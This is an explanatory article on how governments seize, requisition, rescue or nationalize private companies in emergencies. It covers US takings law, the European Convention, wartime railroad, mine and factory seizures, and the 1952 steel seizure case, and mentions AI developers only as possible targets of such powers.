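# Emergency seizure, requisition and rescue of private companies, from the world wars to AI developers

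## How a state takes control of a company, and what limits it

Governments have taken control of private companies in emergencies to keep trains and coal moving in wartime, prevent strikes, stop a failing bank from bringing down others, get masks and hospital beds in a pandemic, and push out foreign owners they distrusted. The control may cover a single shipment or the whole firm, and it may last for weeks or decades. The law in the United States and Europe allows much of this if the government can point to a legal power and, in most cases, pays compensation. The same rules would apply to taking over an AI developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

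### The instruments, from mildest to most intrusive

A priority order interferes little with a company. The company must fill a government contract before its other customers' orders, and it gets paid for the work. In the United States, this power comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act (GAO 2025), a 1950 law for steering industry toward national defense. Title I also authorizes allocation orders, which direct how companies distribute materials, services or facilities.

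In a requisition, the state compels a company to hand over specific goods, or to let the state use particular premises or services, in return for payment. A wholesaler might have to give up its stock of masks, or a private hospital one of its wards, while the rest of the business carries on. In a seizure, the state takes over the company's operations by ordering possession of its plants, mines or railroads. Possession is usually temporary, and the owners keep title.

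A state can take over a company's management through trusteeship or conservatorship. Under a trusteeship, the state or someone it appoints exercises the owner's voting and management rights, while the owner keeps the shares. The American form for troubled financial companies is conservatorship, in which an agency runs the firm in place of its board and shareholders. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back much of the American mortgage market, entered conservatorship in 2008.

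In a rescue, the state supplies money to a company that needs it and takes ownership or control rights in return, often as shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price). Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, traces the American practice to the 1930s, when the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, came to own stakes in about half the nation's banks. In a nationalization, the state becomes the owner of all or a controlling part of a company, by law or by purchase.

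| Instrument | Who holds title | Who manages | Who bears losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | The owners | The existing managers | The company |
| Requisition | The state for goods it keeps, the owners for premises it borrows | The state, for the requisitioned item only | The company, apart from what the state pays for the item |
| Seizure of operations | The owners | A government officer, often through the existing managers | Disputed; in the US, the state for at least the losses it causes |
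| Trusteeship | The owners | The trustee | The company, and so its owners |
| Conservatorship | The shareholders, without their usual powers | The agency | The shareholders first, then the state if it has put in money |
| Share purchase in a rescue | The state and the old shareholders together | Usually a board, on conditions the state sets | All shareholders, the state included |
| Full nationalization | The state | People the state appoints | The state |

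The categories overlap. When the federal deposit insurer took a majority stake in the failing bank Continental Illinois in 1984, this was both a rescue and, by the definition above, a nationalization. The ranking measures how much of the owner's position passes to the state, which may not match how much the owner minds. Shareholders of a nearly bankrupt firm may welcome a purchase that leaves them a small fraction of it.

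### Four questions

Two takeovers that look alike on the first day can end very differently for the company's owners. They can differ in what law allowed the government to act, who ran the company under state control, what the owners received and who set the price, and how the state gave up control, if it did. These factors affect one another. A government that changes how a firm operates may have to pay for the damage, and one that cannot find a buyer remains an owner even if it did not intend to.

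### Legal authority in the United States

An American president has no general power to take over companies and must rely on a statute or the Constitution. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because it found that neither authorized the seizure, according to EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court*.

Congress has often passed the laws that authorize seizures. EBSCO counts more than fifty domestic seizures during the Second World War, under various acts. Title II of the original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let it expire in 1953 while renewing Title I. Most of the act's remaining provisions also have expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, so Congress must keep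 voting to renew them if the government is to retain these emergency powers over industry.

Funding is a separate limit. To buy shares, the US government needs money that Congress has appropriated and, as Harrell adds, a contract or program through which to spend it.

Consent weakens all of these limits in practice. The steel companies opposed Truman's seizure and sued. Harrell argues that a company that signs an agreement giving the government shares is unlikely to challenge it later, even if the company signed under pressure and even if the statute behind the deal does not mention shares. Courts decide only the disputes brought to them, so a deal with a doubtful legal basis can survive for as long as the company prefers it to a lawsuit.

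### Management and exit

A government can take possession of a company and leave its managers in charge of daily operations. When the US government seized coal mines in the 1940s, it had placards reading "United States Property!" posted on mine premises, and the Secretary of the Interior named the president of each mining company as its operating manager for the United States. The seizure orders directed the Secretary to let existing managers carry on as far as the aims of the seizure permitted, according to the lower court's opinion in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, a suit over one such mine, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack. This arrangement makes sense when the government wants to change one decision, such as a wage or a stoppage, and has no staff who know how to mine coal, though it leaves the government dependent on the people who ran the company before the seizure.

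A state can easily end a seizure by handing the plants back, since the owners still hold title. If it holds shares instead, it needs a buyer for them. Since the 1950s, according to Harrell, the United States has generally planned to hold stakes in rescued companies only until the crisis passed. It took warrants in the carmaker Chrysler in 1980 as part of the security for a bailout and sold them at a profit in 1983. But in 2025, President Trump was still talking about returning Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to private ownership, seventeen years after the government took them over.

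### What the United States owes the owners

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use but requires it to pay just compensation. Lawyers call it a taking when the government appropriates property or burdens it so heavily that it owes the owner compensation.

The price is normally fair market value, which is what the property would bring in an ordinary sale between willing parties. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court called this the default measure when the government takes property for public use, but repeated an older holding that courts may apply another standard where market value is too hard to find, or where paying it would be manifestly unjust to the owner or the public. That exception could matter a great deal for a company that has no traded shares, or whose price has swung sharply because of the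 emergency.

Compensation for a temporary seizure is usually calculated much like rent. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government had committed a taking when it held a mine for about five months in 1943 to avert a strike. Justice Black wrote that compensation would ordinarily be the reasonable value of the property's use.

The justices disagreed about who bears the losses of a business the government has seized. Black and three colleagues reasoned that a government that takes possession becomes the proprietor, so it is entitled to the profits and liable for the losses, even if the mine would have lost more under its owners. Justice Reed, whose vote decided the case, worried about how much that rule would cost when the government had to take over railroads or mines with long records of losses. He would have held the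 government liable only for losses that its own acts had caused. Four dissenters would have awarded nothing. The company had lost $36,128.96 under federal control and recovered $2,241.26, mainly the cost of higher wages that it paid to comply with a government board's decision. It had not appealed for the rest. Since no view of losses won five votes, Reed's narrower one is safer for owners to rely on.

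An owner who wants money from the federal government sues in a special court, which was the Court of Claims at the time of the coal cases and is the Court of Federal Claims today. An owner who claims just compensation accepts that the government had the power to act. An owner who denies that power and wants the government to stop asks an ordinary federal court for an injunction, as the steel companies did. A claim of illegal exaction combines the two approaches, seeking the return of money or property that the government obtained without legal authority. A shareholder of AIG, the insurer that the government rescued in 2008, made such a claim.

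### Taking a business over and ordering it to stop

Much depends on whether the government took possession. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry, ordered nonessential gold mines to close. It wanted to save equipment and hoped the miners would move to mining copper and other metals the armed forces needed. Operators had seven days to stop new development work and sixty to stop nearly everything else. The Board sent nobody to run the mines and took none of their machinery.

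The owners sued for compensation and won in the Court of Claims. The government estimated that $30 million to $60 million was at stake. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The majority held that the government had not occupied or used the mines, so the order was a regulation of scarce resources and the owners' losses were incidental to it. The owners had also argued that the order was arbitrary, since earlier rules already kept them from buying new equipment. The majority found that the Board had made a reasoned decision, and added in a footnote that, in any case, the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction.

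The owner of the Pewee mine received some compensation even though the mine kept producing coal, while the owners of the gold mines, which had to stay shut until June 1945, received nothing. An owner may well suffer more from a prohibition than from a seizure, and a government that is short of money has a reason to prefer the prohibition. Some shutdown orders may still require compensation, since the justices said the question depends on the circumstances of each case and they were considering a temporary wartime measure. But a company ordered to stop work has a much weaker claim to payment than one the government seizes.

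### Property under the European Convention

European states follow a looser rule on price. Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions but allows a state to take them in the public interest and under conditions laid down by law. The text does not mention compensation, but judges have read a duty to pay into it as part of a fair balance between the interests of the community and the owner.

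The European Court of Human Rights explains in its guide to the article, updated in August 2025, that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value will normally breach the Convention, and that only exceptional circumstances justify paying nothing. But the Convention does not always guarantee full market value, and the court accepts a legislature's terms unless they are "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Legislatures have the most latitude when they carry out large policies. In *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal quotes the reasoning of an earlier English ruling on the nationalized bank Northern Rock that a state taking one property for a local purpose should pay market value or close to it, whereas full payment might defeat the purpose of a broad social or economic reform.

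Britain nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding industries in 1977. According to the law report *Lithgow and Others* (2021), the government priced the companies by their share value in a period that had ended more than three years before the takeover, and made no allowance for inflation. In Hansard (1986), the record of parliamentary debates, a critic in the House of Lords complained that the state had paid £5.3 million for the shipbuilder Vosper, whose assets he put at £37 million; the company's cash alone, £5.5 million, exceeded the payment. His asset figures may exaggerate the gap, because he opposed the scheme and a company can be worth less than its assets. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in *Lithgow and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986).

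According to the guide, compensation is less likely to be adequate if it covers the land but not the business on it, such as a working quarry, and unreasonable delay in paying counts against the state.

The Convention also distinguishes between depriving an owner of property and controlling its use, and controlling use normally requires no compensation, even when the loss is serious. This is close to the American distinction between the coal and gold mines, but less sharp, because the court in Strasbourg still considers the lack of payment when deciding whether a control on use was fair.

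In *L1T FM Holdings*, the British government had cited national security in ordering an investment group with Russian ultimate owners to sell a broadband company. The group argued that buyers had offered less because they knew it had to sell. The judges treated the order as a deprivation of property but dismissed the appeal, according to the Solicitors Journal's *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, so the group received only the sale price. *Pung* had a similar result in the United States seven months later. The justices accepted the $76,008 that a house had fetched at a tax auction as the baseline for compensation, although the tax assessor had valued it at $194,400. But their reasoning would be hard to apply to a company that has done nothing wrong. They relied on owners generally being able to avoid a tax sale, and a company that the state takes over in an emergency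 usually cannot avoid the takeover.

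## Railroads, factories and mines under federal control, 1917–1951

### The railroads, 1917–1920

At noon on December 28, 1917, nearly nine months after the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the country's railroads. He put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge as Director General of Railroads. McAdoo (1918), in *Report to the President*, counted 2,905 railroad companies with about 1.7 million employees, though he soon gave back some short lines that the war effort did not need.

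The government took over the railroads because they were congested. According to the magazine Financial History (2024), Wilson could either suspend most antitrust laws so that competing railroads could run as one organization, or take over the whole system. Financial History also reports that the country was short more than 114,000 freight cars by the end of 1916. When McAdoo took charge a year later, the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal, many of them waiting at terminals to be unloaded. He reported that this backlog was gone by September 1918.

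Wilson had clear legal authority because a clause in an Army appropriations act of August 1916 allowed the president to take over transportation systems in wartime. He still needed Congress to provide money and set the owners' compensation.

The Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918 (Congress, 1918) let the president guarantee each railroad an annual rent of up to its average operating income over the three years that ended in June 1917. The government kept any earnings above the rent and covered any shortfall from a $500 million fund. It had to return each railroad no later than 21 months after the formal end of the war, in substantially as good repair as when it took control.

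The Lehigh Valley Railroad, which ran from New York Harbor to Buffalo, agreed to a federal rent of $11,321,233.25 a year, according to the Lehigh Valley Railroad Company's *Sixty-Fifth Report* (1919). The rent was the average annual operating income over a three-year base period, which implies a total of about $34 million. The company argued that the rent was about $900,000 a year, or 8 percent, too low, partly because the base period included the Black Tom explosion of 1916, when munitions blew up at its harbor terminal. Under this formula, a single loss of $3 million in the base period would cut the rent by $1 million in every year of federal control.

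The company also complained that the formula gave it no credit for recent improvements that the government was now using. The act allowed the president to pay a different amount when abnormal conditions made the formula "plainly inequitable", but the Railroad Administration replied that the standard return was "entirely adequate".

A railroad that rejected the government's offer could go to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims. In the meantime, the president could advance it up to 90 percent of the estimated rent, or about $10.2 million for the Lehigh Valley. The Lehigh Valley signed in December 1918, almost a year after it lost control of its trains, and received none of the rent that year. It borrowed $2 million from the government, pledging $3.5 million of its bonds, and another $15 million from investors at 6 percent. A company with weaker credit could have run out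 of cash while the government owed it a full year's rent.

### Running the railroads as one system

McAdoo separated the people who ran the trains from the people who represented the shareholders. He wrote that federal managers had to give up any position with the railroad companies because "no man can serve two masters", and that the remaining company officers had no say in operations. Many of the managers still came from those companies. For example, the Lehigh Valley's operating vice-president resigned to become the federal manager of its lines. McAdoo reported that he had cut 400 of the 2,325 officers who earned $5,000 a year or more, but his own table lists another 136 in the new central and regional offices, which makes the net reduction 264.

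Federal control allowed railroads to stop duplicating services. McAdoo closed competing ticket offices, cut advertising and ended the work of salesmen who sought freight for individual lines, which saved an estimated $23.6 million. The average Lehigh Valley train carried nearly 19 percent more freight. But the company complained that pooling had sent some of its traffic over other lines and left it with no sales staff in cities where it had built up goodwill. It also refused 2,300 new freight cars that the Railroad Administration wanted it to buy, because it already owned more than it needed.

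McAdoo raised wages, by as much as 43 percent for the lowest paid, and extended the eight-hour day. To cover this and the rising price of supplies, he increased freight rates by an average of 25 percent, but admitted he was guessing about whether the added revenue would match the added costs. On the Lehigh Valley Railroad, wage increases cost $12.5 million in 1918 while the higher rates brought in about $8.2 million, partly because the new rates took effect only in June.

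Nationally, the government lost $226 million in 1918 after allowing for the rent, and about $192 million more in the first three months of 1919, according to the Railroad Commission of Georgia (1919). *Railway earnings in 1919* reports that the large railroads' net operating income averaged $905 million in the base period, then fell to $693 million in 1918 and $516 million in 1919. Compared with the base-period average, that is a shortfall of about $600 million over two years, not counting the cost of the Railroad Administration.

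Railroad operating expenses in 1919 were 92 percent above the base period, while revenue was up 53 percent. Federal management was only partly responsible for this gap, because private owners would also have faced wartime prices, though they might have wanted to raise rates sooner. McAdoo's successor, Walker Hines, decided in the spring of 1919 not to seek another general rate increase because he thought conditions were too abnormal to judge by.

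The government returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, but on new terms. Congress gave federal regulators power over minimum as well as maximum rates and over part of any earnings above 6 percent, the historian Jeff Asay writes in *USRA and Utah Railroads*. Unions expected to keep their wartime raises. One railroad, the Western Pacific, claimed $14.3 million for lost income and for damage to its track and equipment. A rival's trains had worn out its light rails during federal control. The government kept the Railroad Administration to settle such accounts and abolished it in 1939.

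Wilson had also taken over the telephone and telegraph companies in July 1918. Postmaster General Albert Burleson told them to keep operating through their usual channels, but he raised charges and claimed power over local rates, which state commissions had set until then. The Georgia commission and others disputed this. The Supreme Court sided with Burleson in June 1919, and the companies regained control at the end of July.

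### Seizing a plant during the Second World War

During World War II, the government seized companies in individual labor disputes more than four dozen times, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). It did not take general control of the railroads as it had in 1918.

In June 1941, while the United States was still at peace, a strike stopped work at North American Aviation's aircraft plant in Inglewood, California. No statute authorized the president to seize a plant to end a strike, so Franklin Roosevelt relied on his constitutional powers and sent the Army to seize it. The Army ended the strike and left after about three weeks. Robert Jackson defended the seizure as attorney general, but in 1952, as a Supreme Court justice, he declined to treat it as a precedent for seizing steel mills.

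Congress filled the gap with the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943. It let the president take immediate possession of any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce things the war effort might require. It also gave the National War Labor Board jurisdiction over labor disputes that might substantially interfere with the war.

The seizure of Montgomery Ward tested how far these powers went. The company sold goods by mail and through 600 stores, and its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. In 1942 he accepted a union contract the Board had devised only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. A year later he refused to renew it. His lawyers said neither the Board nor the president had power over a retailer, because it produced nothing for the war.

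The union struck on April 12, 1944. Attorney General Francis Biddle wrote an opinion that the president could seize Montgomery Ward under the 1943 act and, separately, under his wartime constitutional powers. Biddle pointed out that the company had called itself essential to the war effort when it wanted priority ratings, which gave it access to scarce materials. It had obtained tens of thousands of these ratings.

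On April 25 Roosevelt ordered the secretary of commerce to seize the company's Chicago facilities and run them. An under secretary went to Avery's office the next day, followed by a US marshal and almost four dozen soldiers. Avery would not cooperate. On April 27 Biddle had two soldiers carry him out of the building, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of it.

The government gave up control less than two weeks later. A Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. It had also achieved little, since Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. When another strike broke out that December, the government seized Montgomery Ward's operations in nine cities and held them until October 1945.

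The courts never settled whether the seizures were lawful. A district court rejected both of Biddle's arguments. An appeals court reversed that ruling on the statute alone, reading "production" to include handling and transporting goods. That reading stretched the statute a long way, because few large companies in a war economy would fall outside it. The government returned the properties before the Supreme Court decided the case, and the Court then set aside the appeals court's judgment and had the case dismissed as moot.

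### The coal mines and the contempt ruling

Coal operators resisted less, and the government left more of the work to them. In May 1943 it seized most of the nation's mines to avert a strike, but the Pewee Coal Company's president stayed on as operating manager, with instructions to keep running the mine and selling coal, according to the Court of Claims (1950). President Truman seized the soft-coal mines again in May 1946, when the fighting had ended but the 1943 act was still in force, and again left existing managers in place where possible.

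In 1946 the government did take over one part of the owners' role, bargaining with the union. It reached an agreement on wages and conditions with the United Mine Workers and its leader, John L. Lewis. That November Lewis declared the agreement over, and the miners stopped work in defiance of a federal court order. The judge held Lewis and the union in contempt and fined them.

In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the government had become the miners' employer, so a 1932 law barring federal courts from issuing orders against most strikes did not protect the miners against it. The union had argued, with good reason, that the government's role was largely fictional, because the same managers still ran the mines for the same owners. The justices upheld Lewis's $10,000 fine and cut the union's from $3.5 million to $700,000, on condition that it obeyed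 the order.

Seizure therefore let the government obtain a court order against a strike, which the mine owners, as private employers, could not have done. This was true even though the old managers kept their jobs.

### Who pays for losses under federal control

In the Pewee case, decided four years later, the government argued that it had not taken the company's mine. The Supreme Court found this hard to reconcile with the events of 1943, when the government had flown the American flag at every mine and made mine officials agree to act as its agents. The government had also won the case against the union on the basis that a similar seizure was real. Justice Black wrote that a taking followed "almost as a matter of course" from the ruling against the union.

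The company recovered $2,241.26, about 6 percent of its total loss, and that amount met even Justice Reed's narrower test. Most of it had paid for a larger vacation allowance and refunds of charges such as lamp rental, which the War Labor Board had recommended but the company had no legal duty to pay. The four dissenters said nobody had shown that the company could have operated without those concessions. If the alternative was a long strike, federal control might have saved the owners money.

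Reed also wrote that Congress had chosen the 1918 formula, which guaranteed earnings, because nobody could know what a working railroad would rent for over an uncertain period. The guarantee was more generous than Reed's own rule, since it gave the owners their earlier income however badly the railroad did under federal control.

### Paying for customers the Army did not use

A seizure can also damage a business after the government leaves, because customers go elsewhere. In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash clothes for its own personnel. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who were the main shareholders stayed on as operating manager. But the company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its regular customers until the Army left in March 1946.

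A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The owners also wanted payment for their "trade routes", meaning their customer lists and the likelihood that those customers would return. This is a form of going-concern value, the worth of a working business beyond its physical assets. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government had to pay for the temporary use of the trade routes if the owners could prove that this use had value.

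Justice Frankfurter reasoned that when the government takes a building for good, the owner can usually reopen elsewhere and keep the customers, so the government has not taken the business. But the Army took Kimball's laundry only temporarily. If the owners had bought a second laundry, the Army might have returned the first a few months later, leaving them with two plants that they could not both run at a profit. Nor could they realistically have rented out their customers for a year and then reclaimed them. He concluded that the Army had in effect taken the laundry's trade routes for as long as it stayed, even though it had no use for them.

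The opinion limited the owners' recovery to what a buyer would have paid, excluding any special value to them or to the Army. Frankfurter suggested estimating how much the trade routes would have added to net earnings in each year the Army held the business, and discounting those amounts back to the date the occupation began.

A high valuation of the plant helped Kimball's owners claim more rent but weakened their claim for goodwill. The company had earned an average of $39,375 a year before the Army came, and the owners valued the physical plant at about $650,000. At a 6 percent return, the plant alone would account for $39,000 of those earnings, leaving almost nothing to attribute to the customers. One government expert valued the plant at only $433,500, which at the same rate would leave about $13,400 a year. The justices did not choose a rate of return and sent the case back to the trial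 court to decide whether the trade routes had any value that a buyer would pay for.

Justice Douglas, in dissent, objected that the government was paying for what the owner lost rather than for what the government got. He also found it odd that an owner could recover for partial damage to a business during a temporary taking, but not for its complete destruction in a permanent one. Frankfurter answered that a temporary taking leaves the owner fewer ways to save the business. That is persuasive for a laundry waiting to get its plant back, but less so for a business that could not have moved whether the taking was temporary or permanent.

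### The gold mines again

The gold mine owners whom the War Production Board ordered to close in 1942 also lost years of business, but recovered nothing because the government never took possession. Congress had tried to help them in 1952 with a law that let them sue after the usual deadline. The owners argued that the law required payment for their losses, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it only waived the time limit.

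Justice Harlan dissented, pointing out that no other wartime order had expressly required a legitimate, working industry to close at great expense to its owners. In his view, the government wanted only for the mines to stand idle and release their miners, and it had achieved both. Occupying the mines would have had the same practical result, so he saw no reason for payment to depend on whether someone had planted an American flag at the entrance.

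The majority had some evidence that the order was milder than a seizure. It exempted small mines and allowed owners to appeal for hardship. It did not force miners to take other jobs, and few of them moved to the copper and other metal mines that needed them. But the Board soon tightened its control, and from November 1942 owners needed permission to sell certain kinds of machinery. Harlan accepted that courts should be reluctant to pay for wartime rules that affected everyone to some degree, but he objected to treating an order that closed a single industry in the same way.

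## The steel seizure of 1952 and Justice Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, President Truman seized the steel mills, much as the government had seized coal mines in the 1940s. The War Labor Disputes Act had authorized the coal seizure of 1946, but it allowed no new seizures after that year, and Congress had not replaced it. When the steel companies sued, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a president may take over an industry in an emergency without a law that allows it.

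### A wage dispute during the Korean War

American troops were fighting in Korea, and the steel companies were making record amounts of steel and large profits. Steelworkers had not had a raise since 1950, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. In November 1951 their union, the United Steelworkers, asked for 35 cents more an hour. The companies answered that a large raise would ruin them unless they could also raise the price of steel. The government had an interest in the outcome from the start because it was trying to hold down wages and prices to limit wartime inflation.

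The union planned to strike when its contracts expired on December 31. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union agreed to keep working in the meantime. In March the Board recommended a settlement, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, according to the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

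Truman thought he could not let the mills close. His advisers had warned him that stocks of some kinds of ammunition were already low and that a steel shortage could slow the production of atomic weapons. He could probably have kept the mills open by letting the companies charge more, but he told Congress that the increase they wanted was exorbitant and would wreck the government's effort to control prices.

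### The laws Truman did not use

Three laws gave Truman some power over the dispute or over the mills.

| Law | What it allowed | Why Truman did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Taft-Hartley Act, 1947 | A court order delaying a strike for up to 80 days | He thought it unfair to the workers, who had already waited |
| Selective Service Act, 1948 | Seizure of a plant that refused or failed to fill a defense order on time | The mills were filling their orders |
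| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Requisition of equipment and compulsory purchase of land and buildings for defense | The government considered the procedure too slow |

The Taft-Hartley Act was the obvious choice, because Congress had written it for strikes that endangered the country. It let the president appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to delay the strike. But the union had already put off its strike for 99 days at Truman's request. EBSCO's *Steel mill closure* reports that Truman believed the workers deserved a raise and that it would be unfair to make them work another 80 days without one. Unions also hated the act, and 1952 was an election year.

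The Selective Service Act did authorize seizures, but only after a company had failed to fill government orders. The Truman Library notes that the steel companies were not behind on their orders. Truman could perhaps have waited for the strike to stop deliveries and then seized the mills for failing to fill their orders. Earlier laws applied when a company "refused" to supply the government, but Congress had extended them to any company that "fails" to do so, so the wording might have covered a strike. But Truman would have had to place orders with the mills, set a deadline and let it pass while they were shut down, and he wanted to prevent a shutdown.

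The government's lawyers called the requisition procedure in the Defense Production Act, which has since lapsed, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

Truman could also have asked Congress for a new law, as The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022) points out. He had known since December that a strike was possible, but he seized the mills first and informed Congress the next morning.

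### Fifty-five days of government control

On April 8, a few hours before the strike was to begin, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer named the president of each company as its operating manager on behalf of the United States.

The order changed little about how the companies worked. Managers would keep collecting and spending money in the companies' names, and the companies could still pay dividends and interest. But Sawyer gained the power to set wages and working conditions, the one decision the companies had refused to make on the government's terms. He had to return the plants once he judged that they would keep operating and that national defense no longer required the government to hold them.

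Truman told Congress that he found government operation of the mills distasteful and that it could reject his decision. He wrote again twelve days later, but Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

The companies obeyed under protest and went to court. The government argued that the president had inherent power to prevent a catastrophe, and that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for compensation later. A district judge disagreed on every point and ordered Sawyer on April 30 to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on May 3 and ruled for the companies, 6–3, on June 2.

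The justices first had to deal with the argument that the companies could be compensated later, because courts normally refuse an injunction when money would make up for the losses. Justice Black, writing for the majority, rejected this argument for two reasons. Earlier rulings cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything in the Court of Claims when officials had taken their property unlawfully, and government operation of a working business would cause losses that were hard to measure. Both reasons would apply to almost any seizure of a large company without legal authority, so its owners have a good chance of getting the company back instead of waiting years for payment.

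### Why the majority ruled against Truman

All six justices in the majority wrote opinions, and they did not agree on how much power a president has in an emergency.

Black's reasoning was the simplest. A president's power to act must come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and the government did not rely on one. Black did not think the role of commander in chief allowed a president to take private property to stop a labor dispute at home. The president's duty to carry out the laws did not justify the seizure either, because Truman was carrying out a policy of his own. Even if earlier presidents had seized companies without Congress's permission, Black wrote, Congress had not lost its power to make the laws.

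Justice Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the matter more complicated. He believed a long practice that Congress knew about and never questioned could become part of the president's power. He cited *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Court had allowed a president to withdraw public land from sale. Presidents had done this 252 times over 80 years.

Frankfurter then counted the seizures of companies. President Wilson had seized eleven industrial facilities, and said Congress had given him the power to do so each time. Franklin Roosevelt had made twelve seizures before the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943. Three were authorized by existing law, and six came after Congress had declared war. That left three between June and December 1941, including the aircraft plant in California. Frankfurter did not think three cases in six months amounted to a tradition.

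Congress, on the other hand, had often authorized seizures. Frankfurter found at least sixteen laws since 1916 that did so, always with limits on their length, purpose or circumstances. When it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, Congress considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in emergencies and decided not to. The House voted down one such proposal by more than three to one. Members expected a president who needed to seize an industry to ask Congress for the authority.

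Truman's order had no end date, and Frankfurter declined to say whether a president could seize property for a short, fixed period if the seizure would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

### Douglas on who pays

Justice Douglas reasoned that a seizure is a taking, even if it lasts only a week, so the government must pay for it. The Constitution gives the power to raise revenue to Congress, not the president, so he concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure, though it may approve one afterward. If presidents could authorize seizures on their own, they could commit the country to paying for an entire industry before Congress had a say.

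Chief Justice Vinson, who dissented, drew the opposite conclusion from the same rule. He thought the duty to pay protected the companies well enough, and he cited the Pewee coal case as proof that they would receive just compensation. A year earlier, however, Vinson himself had voted to give the Pewee company nothing. *United States v. Russell* (1872) was a better precedent for him. In that case the Court upheld payment to the owner of three steamboats that Army officers had seized during the Civil War. It said that officers could take property in an extreme wartime emergency and that the government would owe full compensation.

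Russell makes it hard to accept Douglas's argument as a rule without exceptions, though an Army officer who needs a boat at once is in a different position from a president who has had more than three months to ask for a law. Douglas's argument also covers only acts for which the government owes compensation, a limit he had no reason to discuss. An order to stop work, like the one that closed the gold mines in 1942, might cost the government nothing. If a president issued such an order without a statute, Black's reasoning would still be a concern, but Douglas's would not apply.

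### Jackson's categories

The government's main precedent was the 1941 aircraft plant seizure, which Justice Robert Jackson had defended as attorney general. Jackson replied that a judge should not treat an advocate's statements as legal authority, even when the judge had been that advocate.

Jackson thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject. He described three situations:

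- **Congress has authorized the act.** The president has all of his own power and all the power that Congress can give him. A court will strongly presume that the act is lawful, and it can normally overturn it only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president has only his own power, but he and Congress may share authority over the subject, or it may be unclear which of them has it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight". He expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory.
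- **Congress has refused.** The president is acting against what Congress has said or implied, so his power is at its weakest. He can win only if the Constitution gives him control of the subject and Congress none.

Jackson then applied these categories to the steel seizure. The government admitted that Congress had not authorized it. Jackson did not think Congress had been silent either, because it had passed laws on when and how the government could take over plants. These laws let the government seize a plant that failed to fill its orders and compel the sale of facilities it needed, and they set out a procedure for strikes that threatened the whole economy. Truman had used none of these procedures and had instead made up his own. That put the seizure in the third category, where he could succeed only by showing that Congress had no power over the matter. He could not show this, because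 the Constitution gives Congress the job of raising and supplying the armed forces.

The government had argued that the president needed the mills to supply troops he had sent to Korea on his own authority. This argument alarmed Jackson more than any other because it would let a president increase his power over the economy at home by sending soldiers abroad without anyone's approval.

Jackson also looked at emergency powers in other countries. The German constitution of 1919 let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency. Governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, and after the last suspension, under Hitler, the rights were never restored. In France and Britain, emergency powers came from parliament, which could withdraw them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if they are controlled by someone other than the person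 using them. He did not think this would leave the United States helpless, because Congress could pass emergency laws in advance. In 1939 the attorney general had listed 99 emergency powers already in force.

Jackson called his categories "somewhat over-simplified", but they became the part of the case that judges use most, probably because they fit most of the justices' views better than Black's opinion does. Justice Burton said he was not deciding what a president could do about an imminent invasion. Justice Clark thought a president had extensive power in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure, and he voted against Truman only because Congress had laid one down. Including Frankfurter, Jackson and the three dissenters, seven justices either accepted some emergency power without a statute or left the question open.

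### Vinson's dissent

Vinson, joined by Justices Reed and Minton, began with the facts. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett had sworn that a strike would quickly cut weapons production. He said military equipment took 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steels, and ammunition took 35 percent of another kind of steel. Most of that ammunition was going to Korea. Other officials described a lack of reserves and the atomic energy program's great demand for steel. The companies had not disputed any of this.

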